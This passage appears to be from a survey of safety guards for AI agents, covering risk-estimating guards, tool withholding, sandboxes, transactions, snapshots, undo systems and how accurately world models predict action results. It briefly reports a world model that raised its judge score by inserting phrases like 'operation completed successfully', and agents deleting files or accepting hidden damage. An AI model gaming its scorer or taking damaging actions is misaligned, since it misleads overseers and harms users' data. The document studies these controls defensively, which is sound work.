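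A more direct test of early warning limited how much of the run the guard could see. The rate of unsafe outcomes on LPS-Bench was 49.8% with the first quarter of the run visible, 27.9% with half, 15.1% with three quarters, and 7.5% with all of it. Zhao and colleagues similarly found that predictions are less accurate over longer horizons. A late warning is useful if the harmful step comes late, but it doesn't help if the agent permanently deletes the lease in the first few minutes.

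### Learning the odds from past runs

If an agent does the same kind of task repeatedly, its past runs show how often an apparently harmless situation leads to trouble. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) presents a guard, earlier called Pro2Guard, that works this way. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

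An expert first chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the expert marks the unsafe ones. The guard then counts how often past runs moved from one state to another:

P(t | s) = (n(s, t) + 1) / (n(s) + k)

Here n(s, t) is the number of recorded moves from state s to state t, n(s) is the total number of recorded moves from s, and k is the number of possible moves from s. Adding 1 to each count stops the guard from treating a possible move as impossible just because no past run made it.

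From these probabilities the guard computes h(s), the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state from s:

h(s) = Σ P(t | s) × h(t)

The sum covers every state t that can follow s. The value of h is 1 for an unsafe state and 0 for a state that can never lead to one.

Suppose a mailbox agent starting to sort old mail has a 30% chance of switching on permanent deletion and, if it does, a 20% chance of destroying something the office needs. If this is the only route to harm, the risk at the start is 0.30 × 0.20 = 6%. A guard with a 5% limit would intervene at once, before the agent had deleted anything. If the chance of switching on permanent deletion were 20%, the starting risk would be 4%, and the guard would intervene only if the agent switched it on, which would raise the risk to 20%.

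Estimating such small risks takes a lot of data. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 runs for each task. A 6% risk would produce about two harmful runs in 30, but if only one occurred, the observed rate would be 3.3%, below the 5% limit. The researchers calculate that estimating the risk to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take between 185 and 1,016 runs, and even that margin is too wide to check a 5% limit. They acknowledge that 30 runs are too few for a formal guarantee and say they wanted to test whether the guard is useful without one.

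Without a guard, an agent based on GPT-4o-mini behaved unsafely 40.6% of the time in simulated household tasks and completed 59.4% of them. When the guard stopped the agent at any risk above 10%, unsafe behaviour fell to 2.6%, but completion fell to 10.4%. Much of the safety gain came from preventing the agent from finishing its tasks. Adding a warning to the agent's prompt instead of stopping it gave a better balance, with 14.1% unsafe behaviour and 47.7% completion.

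Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also tested the guard on a driving simulator, where the driver combines neural networks and hand-written code rather than using a language model. The longest warning came 38.66 seconds before a collision, but at that setting the guard also raised an alarm on every safe run. At a setting that raised no false alarms, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds, and in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the collision. At that setting, the guard intervenes only when the estimated risk exceeds 70%, far above a 5% limit.

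Once the guard has calculated h for every state, each check takes less than 50 milliseconds for up to 32 states. But the number of possible states can double with every condition the expert adds. The method also assumes that the future depends only on the current state, not on how the agent got there. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues warn that a poor choice of conditions can therefore hide delayed effects. If no condition records that the game project needs the old driver, the state before the update is the same whether or not the project exists, so the guard gives both cases the same risk.

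### Finding the point of no return

A guard can also check whether harm will still be avoidable after the proposed action, rather than estimate how likely harm is. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI) takes this approach from control theory, the study of how to regulate machines and other changing systems. For example, braking or steering can save a car heading towards a wall only up to a certain point, so a guard has to act before then.

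The method needs a margin, ℓ, which measures the distance from failure and is negative once failure has occurred. The value of a situation z is then:

V(z) = the maximum, over all strategies, of the minimum of ℓ over time

V is how close the agent comes to failure if it does everything it can to avoid failing. If V is negative, failure is certain whatever the agent does. The guard, ReGuard, estimates the same quantity for each proposed action. If the estimate is above zero, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the guard replaces it with the action it predicts will keep the agent furthest from failure.

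In a shopping task used to test ReGuard, an agent can make failure unavoidable without making an obvious error. A cart holds seven items that cost $469.89 in total. The agent can remove five of them before checkout, and the total must then be no more than $50. The table shows the steps taken by an unguarded agent built on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The last column is calculated from the item prices.

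| Removal | Price of removed item | Total in cart | Lowest total still possible at checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $68.50 | $401.39 | $31.46 |
| 2 | $23.95 | $377.44 | $31.46 |
| 3 | $14.47 | $362.97 | $50.99 |
| 4 | $34.00 | $328.97 | $118.98 |
| 5 | $209.99 | $118.98 | $118.98 |

The total falls with every removal, so each one would look like progress to a guard that checked only the next total. But after the third removal, the agent can no longer meet the budget, because even if it then removes the two most expensive items, it ends up 99 cents over. From the same starting cart, ReGuard finished at $40.94.

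Pandya and colleagues tried only eight starting carts. ReGuard stayed within the budget for seven of them, and the unguarded Llama 3.1 8B did so for five. GPT-4o also stayed within it for seven, without any special training. ReGuard's result is respectable for a much smaller model, but the task doesn't show that an agent built on a capable model needs such a guard.

In the driving tests, a language model read a description of a car's position and nearby obstacles, then chose how to steer. With ReGuard choosing every action, the car reached its goal safely in 77.3% of runs, compared with 39.5% for GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting. A similar guard that received exact positions instead of text succeeded in 85.2% of runs.

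Pandya and colleagues also built a guard that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash, and combined it with a separately trained recovery strategy. When the recovery strategy drove the whole way, it did nearly as well as the exact-position guard. It hardly helped when paired with the next-action guard, which often detected an imminent crash too late for the car to avoid it. The warning has to come while the recovery strategy can still prevent the crash, so ReGuard learns the two jointly.

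ReGuard still flagged as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which its recovery strategy went on to fail. It overestimated its ability to recover, so it sometimes allowed the car to get too close.

For a mailbox agent, recovery often means stopping. If the agent is about to delete the lease, the guard can keep the lease safe by refusing the action, but refusing an action doesn't make a moving car safe. The method is better suited to harm already under way. After the agent leaves the supplier's mailing list, the late fee isn't certain until the payment deadline passes. Before then, the office can rejoin the list or pay the bill. A guard that could calculate that deadline could work out how long it had to act.

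Training a guard to make that calculation requires a simulator with reliable information about which outcomes are harmful, which Pandya and colleagues list as a limitation. A cart total is easy to simulate, but a simulated office would have to include the newsletter's hidden role as a payment reminder. Their guard also learns one fixed definition of failure, so an office with different rules would need a newly trained guard.

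### Withholding dangerous tools in advance

Sometimes a guard only needs to recognise that the agent is entering a situation where a mistake would be serious. *SafeMCP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) presents a guard that responds by taking tools away from the agent. It runs on the server that supplies those tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to software.

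When the agent calls a tool, the guard predicts the resulting state and classifies it. A state is "critical" if nothing has gone wrong yet but some available tool could cause a catastrophic failure. If the predicted state is critical, the guard removes the dangerous tools from the list the agent receives for its next step. If the guard predicts that the current call would lead to an unsafe state, it blocks the call.

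In one illustration, an agent logs in as an administrator to complete a task, and the login gives it access to a tool that turns off the firewall. Without that tool, the agent opens only the network ports it needs. Similarly, after the agent selects every message older than five years, a mailbox guard could withhold the permanent deletion command and leave the trash command. The lease could then still be recovered from the trash, even if the guard didn't know it existed.

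Wang and colleagues trained the guard, based on Qwen3-8B, to predict the results of tool calls and identify later steps that could be unsafe. They tested it on 144 tasks from ToolEmu. With GPT-4o as the agent, the safety rate rose from 42% to 99%, while the share of tasks completed usefully fell from 25% to 22%. AgentMonitor, a reactive guard, reached 81% safety with the same 22% usefulness. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the agent, safety rose from 63% to 94%, but usefulness fell by more than it had with GPT-4o, from 54% to 42%.

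These are older agents. The training examples used tools from ToolEmu and AgentHarm, another of the test benchmarks, so the guard had already learned how those tools behave, even though Wang and colleagues kept the test instructions out of the training data. On Agent-SafetyBench, which was new to the guard, its average safety score was 77.6%, compared with 31.2% for an unguarded agent. This suggests the method works beyond familiar tools, though less well.

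As with JANUS, much of the benefit remained without the training in prediction. With GPT-4o-mini on ToolEmu, the safety rate was 42% with no guard, 80% with a guard that skipped the training stage on tool results and later unsafe steps, and 98% with the full guard. The reduced guard still wrote a predicted state before judging it, so this comparison doesn't separate the effects of foresight and judgement either.

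Wang and colleagues also report that the running cost fell from $2.42 to $1.50 because the agent made 382 calls instead of 584. Part of that saving probably comes from stopping unsafe runs early rather than from greater efficiency.

This guard predicts the result of only one tool call and identifies which tools would be dangerous from there. This is easier than forecasting a whole run, because the guard only has to identify that permanent deletion could do damage, without predicting which deleted message someone will later need. However, it withholds only tools that look dangerous, so the "unsubscribe" button would probably stay available, and the driver installer might too.

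### Simulating the effects of advice

The predictions that reach furthest ahead come from work on advice rather than tool use. *Beyond Reactive Safety* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tries to predict what would happen in society if people followed a language model's answer. A language model lists events that could follow, then events that could follow from those, and so on. It gives each event a likelihood and a severity of low, medium or high, and estimates whether it would happen within days, months or years.

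The system selects the most likely and serious events and identifies groups of people they would affect, such as small business owners or rural communities. It then describes each group's probable concerns and uses them to revise the original answer. Sun and colleagues can also train the model to prefer the revised answers, which avoids repeating this process for every question.

Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, generated 100 test prompts that look harmless but could lead to bad consequences if someone acted on the answer, and a human annotator checked them. The reported improvement on these prompts was more than 20%. On three existing safety benchmarks, the revised answers won more than 70% of comparisons on average. When GPT-4o-mini both wrote the answers and predicted the events, the method won 99% of comparisons on AdvBench, a set of openly harmful requests that take little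 foresight to recognise. On WildGuardMix, it won between 50% and 55%, depending on the method it was compared with.

These comparisons measure whether the answers improved, not whether the predicted events would happen. An imagined chain of events can improve an answer just by prompting the model to consider more people. That is reasonable when the simulation produces advice that a person can weigh, but a guard that blocks actions because of events it expects in two years would need much better evidence that those events are likely.

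## When is it better to run an action in a copy, or make it reversible?

A guard that uses a model to predict what a tool will do can be wrong. For many actions, the agent can instead find out what the tool does by previewing the action, running it in a copy, or running it for real while someone can still cancel it. A person or a model still has to judge whether the result is harmful.

Suppose the office keeps its suppliers in a database of 1,200 rows, with payment due dates stored as free text, and asks an agent to turn the due dates into a proper date column. A change like this to a database's structure is called a migration. The agent's script adds a date column, converts each old entry, and deletes the old column. But 37 entries contain notes such as "end of month, call first", which the script can't convert. It leaves those dates blank, and deleting the old column destroys the only copy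 of those notes.

### Previewing the migration

In a dry run, a tool works out what a command would do without doing it. The agent runs the command with the dry-run option, reads the report, and decides whether to run the real command. For the migration, the report might list one column added, 1,200 rows updated and one column deleted. The deletion might prompt a careful reviewer to ask for a backup. But the report wouldn't show the 37 blanks, because the tool hasn't converted anything yet.

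A dry run takes little time and needs no copy, but it is only available if the tool's developer has built it. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) note that AWS and Kubernetes, two widely used systems for running software, already let users test whether a request would succeed. They suggest that services also show users the state an agent's action would produce, so that users can approve the action first.

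A dry run is still a prediction, made by the tool's own code instead of by a language model. It should usually be right about the tool's direct effects, but it can miss what other programs do in response.

### Running the migration in a copy

To try the migration in a real sandbox, the agent copies the database, runs the script on the copy, and compares the copy's contents before and after. The comparison shows that 37 due dates have become blank, so the agent can fix the script and try again in a fresh copy. This works even if nobody suspected that the column contained notes, but someone still has to spot the 37 blanks among 1,200 changed rows. *StagedWorkspace* (2026) describes a workspace that helps by showing proposed changes in a form that suits the file, such as cell by cell for a spreadsheet.

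Copying a whole database for every attempt takes too many resources, according to *Supporting Our AI Overlords* (2025). A branch, which is a separate version that shares its unchanged data with the original, takes fewer. *Zeta-Lite* (2026) presents a small database in which an agent can create a branch, change its data and structure, and then merge it into the original or discard it. At Neon, a database service, agents created 20 times more branches and performed 50 times more rollbacks than people did.

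Working in branches can also be slow. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) reports that in systems designed for branching, reading data became 5 to 4,000 times slower, depending on the number of branches and how many operations ran at once. Systems designed for fast reading took 25 to 1,500 times longer to create a branch.

A copy can also differ from the production system, the one people use. A copy made last week lacks the suppliers added since. If the agent has administrator rights only in the copy, a script that worked there may stop halfway in production. And if the accounting program reads the old date column but isn't connected to the copy, the program will break only when the real migration runs.

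Some differences between the copy and the original are deliberate. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that runs an agent's commands in a copy of its working folder. The copy leaves out some large or frequently changing subfolders, including the one with the project's version history, and has no network access by default. This saves time and prevents leaks, but a command that needs the history or the network will behave differently there. GoEX departs further from the original by having a language model create a bare-bones version of the database to test whether a command can be undone. A model given only the database's structure would probably fill the date column with tidy dates, so the test would miss the problem with the notes.

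### Running the migration in a transaction

A transaction groups database commands so that the database keeps all of their changes or none. The agent opens a transaction, runs the script on the real data, and counts the blank dates. It can then commit the transaction to make the changes permanent, or roll it back to undo them. If last week's copy had 37 unreadable entries and the office has since added four more, the agent will find all 41.

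The main drawback is delay, because other users may have to wait while the transaction is open. GoEX can instead commit the change immediately and have a language model write a command to reverse it. Other users can then carry on working, but Patil and colleagues warn that the reversal may not behave as expected. A transaction also covers only its own database, and some databases cannot roll back changes to their structure.

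The agent has to open the transaction before it makes the change. Waghmare and Sufi tested a tool for SQLite, a common database program, that committed each update before returning its result. When they then issued a rollback command, no transaction was open. They could restore the old values only because they had saved them beforehand.

### Snapshots and delayed deletion

A snapshot records the state of the real system before the agent acts on it, so that someone can restore that state if the result is bad. Snapshots don't show an action's consequences in advance, but they can be quick to take. *DeltaBox* (2026) gives typical times of 10 to 100 milliseconds to record a disk and 0.2 to 2 seconds to record a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer. A disk snapshot doesn't include the memory of running programs, so after a restore, a program may carry on with data that no longer matches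 its files.

Somebody also has to notice the damage while the snapshot still exists. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025) describes a system that takes a snapshot before any command that might change something, restores the snapshot if the command reports an error, and discards it otherwise. If the migration script finished without an error, this system would discard the only record of the 37 notes.

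Restoring a snapshot late can destroy other people's work. Waghmare and Sufi let an agent's tool edit a file, added a later edit by someone else, and then restored the original. This erased the later edit in all eight tests, which used four versions of a small text file. When the edits were in different paragraphs, a method that merged the changes removed the agent's edit and kept the other person's. When both had changed the same line, it stopped and left the file unchanged.

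Delayed deletion hides an item at once but erases it only after a waiting period. This shows whether anybody misses the item, but it uses more storage and keeps personal data for longer. It works well for a newsletter that someone reads every week, but badly for the lease, because a 30-day waiting period would probably end before anyone needed it.

Tools can also save what they are about to destroy. *CoAgent* (2026) proposes that developers write every tool in three parts: one to save what an undo needs, one to act, and one to reverse the action. Before deleting a database, for example, the tool would save its structure and rows. The system clears these saved files when the agent's session commits, so the undo works only until then.

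### Holding messages and payments

Software can delay sending an email until the rest of the agent's task has succeeded. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this for emails and money transfers. When the agent calls the email tool, the system stores the message and notifies the agent that the message is queued. It sends the message if the task commits and discards it if the task fails. While the message waits, a reviewer can read its exact text and recipient. But the agent can't receive a reply until the message is sent.

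Atomix holds only some actions. When it books a trip, it reserves the flight, hotel and car immediately but holds the confirmation email. If a later step fails, it cancels the reservations in reverse order, perhaps paying a cancellation fee for the hotel.

Mohammadi and colleagues tested this with 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or the agent was using outdated information. The table shows how many went out anyway.

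| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Reversing actions after a failure | 400 |
| Returning the agent to a checkpoint and retrying | 200 |
| Atomix with the email tool wrongly labelled | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method sent all 500 valid emails, so Atomix didn't succeed by blocking everything. Like Atomix, two older methods sent no invalid emails, but they needed 30 and 50 lines of code for each tool, compared with 17 for Atomix. A serious weakness of Atomix is that a developer who labels a tool incorrectly can lose most of the protection.

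In these tests, there was always a signal that the email should not go out. Atomix doesn't check whether a message is appropriate unless a developer adds that check. Without one, it would hold the staff complaint until every step had succeeded, then send it to the contractor. Holding also can't guarantee that several external actions either all happen or all fail. If Atomix releases a payment and the accompanying email then fails, the payment has still gone out.

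### Undo for whole tasks

GoEX was an early attempt to build undo into the software that runs an agent. It is based on the idea that people often find it easier to judge an action by its result than to check it beforehand. For each request to an online service, the developer can supply a reversing request, or a language model can write one. GoEX then records whether the reversal worked. Patil and colleagues accept that the model may be wrong once for each new kind of request, but even one mistake is serious if it deletes an important document, such as a lease. When no reversal exists, GoEX limits the damage by giving the agent access only to the services the task needs. Patil and colleagues describe the design but report no figures on how well it works.

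Newer systems often keep the agent's changes separate until someone accepts them. For *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. Of the reports with a known outcome, 40% involved permanent losses. People are probably more likely to report serious losses, so the share among all such accidents may be lower.

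The YoloFS system stores an agent's file changes separately from the real files. The agent sees its changes as if they had been made to the real files, and after each command it receives a list of the files it created, changed or deleted. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. At the end, the user accepts or rejects the remaining changes.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 11 tasks in which an ordinary-looking command also did hidden damage. Without YoloFS, the agent, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, allowed the damage in 10 tasks and asked the user in the other. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In one of these, a program meant to tidy code also deleted two documents. The agent saw the deletions and restored the previous snapshot before reading the program to find out why.

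In the other three tasks, the agent saw the changes and accepted them. For example, one installer had overwritten the project's settings, and the agent treated this as normal. The user could still have rejected the changes, but the experiment didn't test whether real users would. The projects also had only 10 to 41 lines of code, so the damage was easier to spot than it would be among thousands of changed files.

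YoloFS caused little disruption to ordinary work. On 112 routine tasks, the agent succeeded 99% of the time with YoloFS and 98% without it. It needed the user's input an average of 0.4 times per task with YoloFS, compared with 0.9 times without it.

Cordon keeps an agent's file changes separate and holds its messages, then checks the whole task before committing either. In one test, a cleanup command tried to delete many files in a folder where the agent had permission to work. Cordon discarded the deletions because there were more than its limit allowed. Chen, Dong and colleagues created 45 risky tasks, and an unprotected agent caused harm in all of them. Imitations of existing defences stopped 14 before the harm took effect, while Cordon stopped all 45. But the same researchers designed Cordon, the tasks and the imitations, so Cordon may do less well against risks they didn't plan for.

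### What undo can't reach

Undo can't reverse a disclosure, so YoloFS asks the user before an agent reads sensitive files. A mistaken payment may be refunded if the recipient agrees. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that outside services label everything an agent does during a task, so that they can reverse those actions as a group. Until services do this, the agent's own software can only try to make up for a mistaken payment.

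Waghmare and Sufi drafted labels for 536 agent tools. Of the 203 that change something, they labelled 115, or 57%, as irreversible. When one of them reviewed a sample with an AI system's help, only about half of the new ratings matched the draft, and in most of the other cases the reviewer classed the tool's changes as harder to undo. The true share is uncertain, but undoing actions clearly can't be the only safeguard.

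Backups can also disappear along with the original, as happened at the software company PocketOS. Zhong and colleagues point out that Git, a common program for tracking file versions, keeps its history in an ordinary folder. An agent that deletes a project can delete the history too. A backup is much safer where the agent has no permission to delete anything.

### A rule for choosing

The choice depends first on whether someone can undo the action. If an exact undo exists and has worked in a test, the agent can act, compare the result with the earlier state, and reverse any mistake. It then needs to predict only harm that might happen before the undo, such as a colleague missing an urgent message while it is in the trash.

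If there is no exact undo but the effects stay inside systems that the office can copy, the choice depends on the copy's cost. A copy is worth building when:

p × L × d > c

Testing an action in a copy first is worthwhile when p × L × d > c, where p is the chance that the action causes a loss, L is the size of the loss, d is the share of such losses that the copy would reveal, and c is the cost of building and using the copy. If a bad migration would cost $5,000, the copy would reveal 80% of problems, and the copy costs $40, it is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 1%. The office still has to estimate p, but only well enough to tell whether it is above or below 1%. If the copy costs more than it would save, the office can predict the result with a model and ask a person about anything doubtful, or save the old data first so that the change can be undone.

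If an action would reach an outsider, running it in a copy can't show how that person will respond, so the agent should hold the action. Waghmare and Sufi recommend that an agent never take an irreversible action without a person's approval.

One task may need several of these methods. For the migration, the agent can use a copy to find and fix the 37 unreadable dates without making anyone wait. For the real run, *Pollard* (2026) suggests stopping the programs that are using the database, then settling any unfinished work, and then making a backup before changing anything. The agent can then run the corrected script in a transaction and check the dates again before committing. It still has to predict how the accounting program will react, because neither the copy nor the transaction includes that program.

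## How accurate are predictions of what an action will do?

When an agent can't test an action on a copy of the system, it has to rely on a prediction, as the office does with its accounting program. Some of the most detailed evidence on such predictions comes from terminals, where an agent types commands and reads text replies. Researchers can run the same command on a real machine and compare its output with the prediction word for word.

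### A test of 700 difficult scripts

Imgrund and colleagues tested two language models that can imitate a terminal. One was the smaller version of Qwen-AgentWorld, which *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) presents as a world model for seven kinds of agent work, including terminals, phones and web browsers. The other was Meta's Code World Model, which was trained partly on records of programs running in Python and in isolated environments (*CWM*, 2025).

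Another language model wrote 700 short scripts (files of commands that a computer runs in order), 100 for each of seven sources of difficulty, such as long running times. The researchers ran every script in a real sandbox, with limits of 30 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. They asked each world model to predict the script's printed output and its exit code, a number that shows whether a program succeeded or failed. A prediction generally had to match exactly to count as correct.

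Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the exit code correctly for 91% of scripts and the output for 48%. The Code World Model predicted them correctly for 77% and 23%. It has no official instructions for imitating a terminal, so it received the ones written for Qwen-AgentWorld, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

Of the 700 scripts, 612 ended cleanly, so a program that always answered "success" would have scored 87%. That is only about four points below the 91% and well above the Code World Model's score.

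These figures come from scripts that Imgrund and colleagues designed to approximate the worst accuracy a user might encounter, so 48% is not an estimate of how often a world model correctly predicts what an ordinary command will do.

### A bias towards predicting success

The results look very different when the scripts are grouped by what happened on the real machine.

| Real outcome | Scripts | Exit code right, Qwen-AgentWorld | Exit code right, Code World Model |
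|---|---|---|---|
| Clean exit | 612 | 97% | 88% |
| Error | 13 | 31% | 8% |
| Ran out of time or memory | 75 | 49% | 1% |

The 31% represents four correct predictions out of only 13 scripts, so the true rate for errors could be much higher or lower. But across both kinds of failure, Qwen-AgentWorld gave the right exit code for about 41 of 88 failed scripts. Imgrund and colleagues conclude that both models are biased towards predicting success.

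This bias is dangerous when a later step depends on an earlier one. Suppose an agent writes a script that backs up the mailbox and then permanently deletes the old messages. If the disk is full, the backup fails, and unless the script stops at the error, it still deletes the messages. If a world model wrongly predicts that the backup will succeed, a guard relying on that prediction would have no basis for blocking the script.

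One possible cause of wrong predictions is that training examples mostly show actions succeeding. In one case from *MiraBench* (2026), a test of world models for robots, the instruction specified that a robot would fail to lift a milk carton, but the predicted video showed the robot lifting it cleanly. The paper attributes this to the model having seen mostly successful attempts during training.

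Scoring methods can also encourage false predictions of success. During Qwen-AgentWorld's training, a language model scored the predicted replies, and the world model learned to raise its score by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully". The developers then added automatic checks that such phrases couldn't influence, and required exact matches wherever the correct reply was fully determined.

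However, other tests suggest that the bias isn't universal. *GlobeBench* (2026) tested 20 models, which predicted success in only 6.58% of their answers about actions that ended in an error or were blocked. The models had more trouble with actions that worked, where most of their wrong answers correctly predicted success but described the wrong resulting state.

*Qwen-AgentWorld* also separately tested terminal errors that followed from known facts, such as the error from trying to delete a file that didn't exist. The smaller Qwen-AgentWorld model reproduced 67.3% of these errors, the larger one 77.7%, and GPT-5.4 88.7%. Models may therefore be fairly good at predicting a failure when they have the facts that cause it, but predict success too often when those facts are missing.

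Both terminal models also greatly underestimated running times. When Imgrund and colleagues extended the time limit to an hour, both models' estimates were too low in 95% of cases, and a substantial share were off by more than 20 minutes. The Code World Model predicted less than one second for 90% of scripts, and Qwen-AgentWorld did so for 19%.

The paper also reports that 21% of scripts were still running after an hour. This can't be 21% of all 700 scripts, which would be 147, because only 75 had exceeded the earlier limits. The timing results probably cover only the 100 scripts designed to test long computations.

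One script calculates a value of the Ackermann function, which has a short definition but can take an extremely long time to compute. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted the correct answer, 65,533, as if the script would finish within 30 seconds. The real script hadn't finished after an hour. Imgrund and colleagues suggest that the model may have memorised the answer without accounting for the computation needed to reach it. An agent that trusted such a prediction could tie up the office's mail server for hours, even if it deleted no messages.

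### The missing workspace setting

Imgrund and colleagues give an example of how a reasonable assumption can lead to serious damage. A script is supposed to delete files left over from building a program. It finds them using GITHUB_WORKSPACE, an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read). When GitHub, a service for storing and building code, runs such scripts on its machines, this variable holds the location of the project's folder. The world model assumes that the variable has been set and predicts an ordinary clean-up.

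But nobody has set the variable on the agent's machine, and a terminal normally replaces an unset variable with nothing. The path that should lead to the project's "bin" folder then leads to "/bin", so the script deletes the basic system programs that the computer keeps there.

The world model's assumption would have been correct on GitHub's machines. Reading the script more skillfully wouldn't have helped, because the script doesn't show whether the variable is set on a particular computer.

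Correctly predicting the exit code would not necessarily have helped either. If the deletion ran without an error, it would return the same success code whether it removed old build files or the system's programs.

An exact prediction of an action's output can still miss lasting damage. For example, Gmail returns an empty reply after a permanent deletion. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, address this with a simulator that keeps a separate record of the current state and updates it after each action.

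### What better models can and can't fix

Imgrund and colleagues distinguish weaknesses of current language models from limits that will probably remain. The table covers six of their seven groups of scripts. It leaves out the group that tested one way people can deliberately manipulate a world model's predictions.

| Source of difficulty | Output right, Qwen-AgentWorld | Output right, Code World Model | Could a better model fix it? |
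|---|---|---|---|
| Code that looks familiar but behaves differently | 91% | 31% | Yes |
| Very long output | 25% | 16% | Probably |
| Long running time | 48% | 31% | Only in part |
| Chance and timing | 31% | 9% | No |
| Details of the installed software | 41% | 9% | Only with information about the machine |
| Networks and devices | 5% | 11% | Only with current information |

The difference between the two models on familiar-looking code suggests that training can help. One script looked like a standard list search, but a bug made it run forever. Qwen-AgentWorld identified the bug and correctly predicted no output, while the Code World Model predicted the output of a correct version.

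Long outputs are hard to predict because a language model has to generate every word. Asked to predict the result of running a script that prints "hello" a million times, Qwen-AgentWorld produced the word 18,380 times and never gave an exit code. A better model might predict the exit code without writing out the whole output.

**Unknown local state.** A model can know a lot about software in general and still be wrong about a particular machine. One script used a recently added option of a command that measures file sizes. Both models recognised the option and predicted that the command would work, but it failed because the sandbox had an older version that lacked the option.

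The remedy is to give the model more information about the machine, such as which versions are installed. *Qwen-AgentWorld* reports that simulations become less faithful without a detailed description of the starting state. But somebody has to know which details matter. A full list of the office's software wouldn't show that the supplier's newsletter is also a payment reminder.

Information about networks and other services can be out of date by the time the agent acts. One script checked the status of a network connection. Both models predicted that the connection was working, but it did not exist in the sandbox. A guard can check that a supplier's website is available, but the site can still go offline before the agent submits a payment.

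Other people's choices create a similar problem. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) tested language models as simulators of multiplayer games. When the other players' moves were unknown, an agent succeeded more often in games simulated by GPT-6-Sol and specially trained models than in the real game. When replayed in the real game, the plans from those simulations succeeded far less often than plans the agent had made there. Using predictions to choose between moves helped mainly when the agent already knew what the other players would do, and a mailbox agent rarely knows how other people will act.

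Some programs can produce different results each time they run. In one script, three processes each write a letter, and the order depends on which process the computer runs first. Qwen-AgentWorld predicted XYZ, the order in which the processes appear in the script, but the run the researchers inspected produced YXZ.

A guard could collect several predictions to check whether an action has more than one possible result. But a language model's outputs aren't random in the way a random number generator's are, so the share of predictions that show an accident isn't a reliable estimate of the accident's probability.

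**Running time.** Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether it will ever finish. This is known as the halting problem. Better models can still recognise many slow programs, but predicting how long some programs will run takes as much work as running them. A time limit reduces the potential damage, but stopping a program early can leave a task partly done.

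### Accuracy on ordinary work

*Qwen-AgentWorld* includes a test based on more ordinary tasks, with 2,170 steps from recordings of capable agents working on existing benchmarks. A language model compared each predicted reply with the real one and rated the prediction on five qualities, such as factual accuracy and consistency with earlier steps. The combined score runs from 0 to 100, but it isn't a percentage of correct predictions.

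The larger Qwen-AgentWorld averaged 58.71, compared with 58.25 for GPT-5.4 and 56.39 for the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld. Claude Opus 4.8 had the best score on terminal tasks, 59.18. Web searches were the hardest to predict, with a best score of 37.82.

The scoring doesn't penalise some mistakes that would matter to a guard. For terminal tasks, a world model can't determine what was in a file before the session began, so the judge accepts any plausible contents. This is a fair way to compare simulators, but a guard needs the actual contents.

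Models also had trouble keeping track of changes they had been told about. Researchers used separate automatic checks to test whether predictions reflected earlier events, for example when an agent read a file it had changed. On terminal tasks, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 56.1% of these checks, and the smaller Qwen-AgentWorld passed 46.3%.

An agent's own expectations can be more accurate, at least when it writes them down. *Qwen-AgentWorld* tested a different Qwen model as an agent in a terminal. Of the explicit predictions in the model's reasoning, 69.9% agreed with what happened, and this rose to 78.3% after the model was trained to predict the results of actions. These figures aren't directly comparable with Imgrund and colleagues' results, because the predictions only had to agree in meaning and steps without a prediction weren't counted.

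In one task, the agent had to set up a mailing list, but the mail server kept rejecting the list's address. Before the extra training, the agent wrongly predicted that the server would decide where to send a message before checking whether the recipient existed. The agent kept changing the delivery settings until it ran out of time. The trained agent predicted the correct order and added the address to the server's valid recipients, which solved the problem.

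### When simulators come close to perfect

Accuracy can be much higher in a restricted environment. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested how well existing language models and small models trained on recorded actions and results made predictions in five text-based environments. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4.5 (given three examples) and a trained model with 7 billion parameters predicted the next state exactly.

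| Environment | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Trained small model |
|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| Science experiments | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| Text adventure games | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| Online shop | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| Software tools | 0.0% | 48.9% |

Exact matching underestimates accuracy when the same result can be described in different words, especially in the adventure games and software tools. Even so, a small model trained on the right environment predicted results more accurately than a much more capable model without that training.

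For the household and science tasks, the world model also received a full description of the starting state, which it did not get in the other environments. The environments differ in other ways too, so the results don't isolate the value of that description. But they are consistent with the terminal tests, where models did badly when they lacked facts about the machine. An office's software is probably more like the shop and tool environments than a simulated kitchen.

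An imperfect world model can still be useful before an irreversible step. In the online shop, checking out ends the task, so the agent can't correct a mistaken purchase. Li and colleagues let agents use the world model to predict the result before checking out. If it predicted failure, the agent continued shopping. With up to two of these checks, all seven agents completed more tasks. GPT-5's success rate rose from 51.0% to 53.3%, and GPT-4-turbo's rose from 17.7% to 33.3%.

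More checks didn't always help. When GPT-4-turbo could check up to 50 times, its success rate was only 25.6%. Li and colleagues think repeated checking changes the agent's behaviour, which makes the world model's predictions less reliable. The experiment measured whether the agent shopped successfully, not whether harm was prevented, so a guard's forecasts of risk need separate testing.

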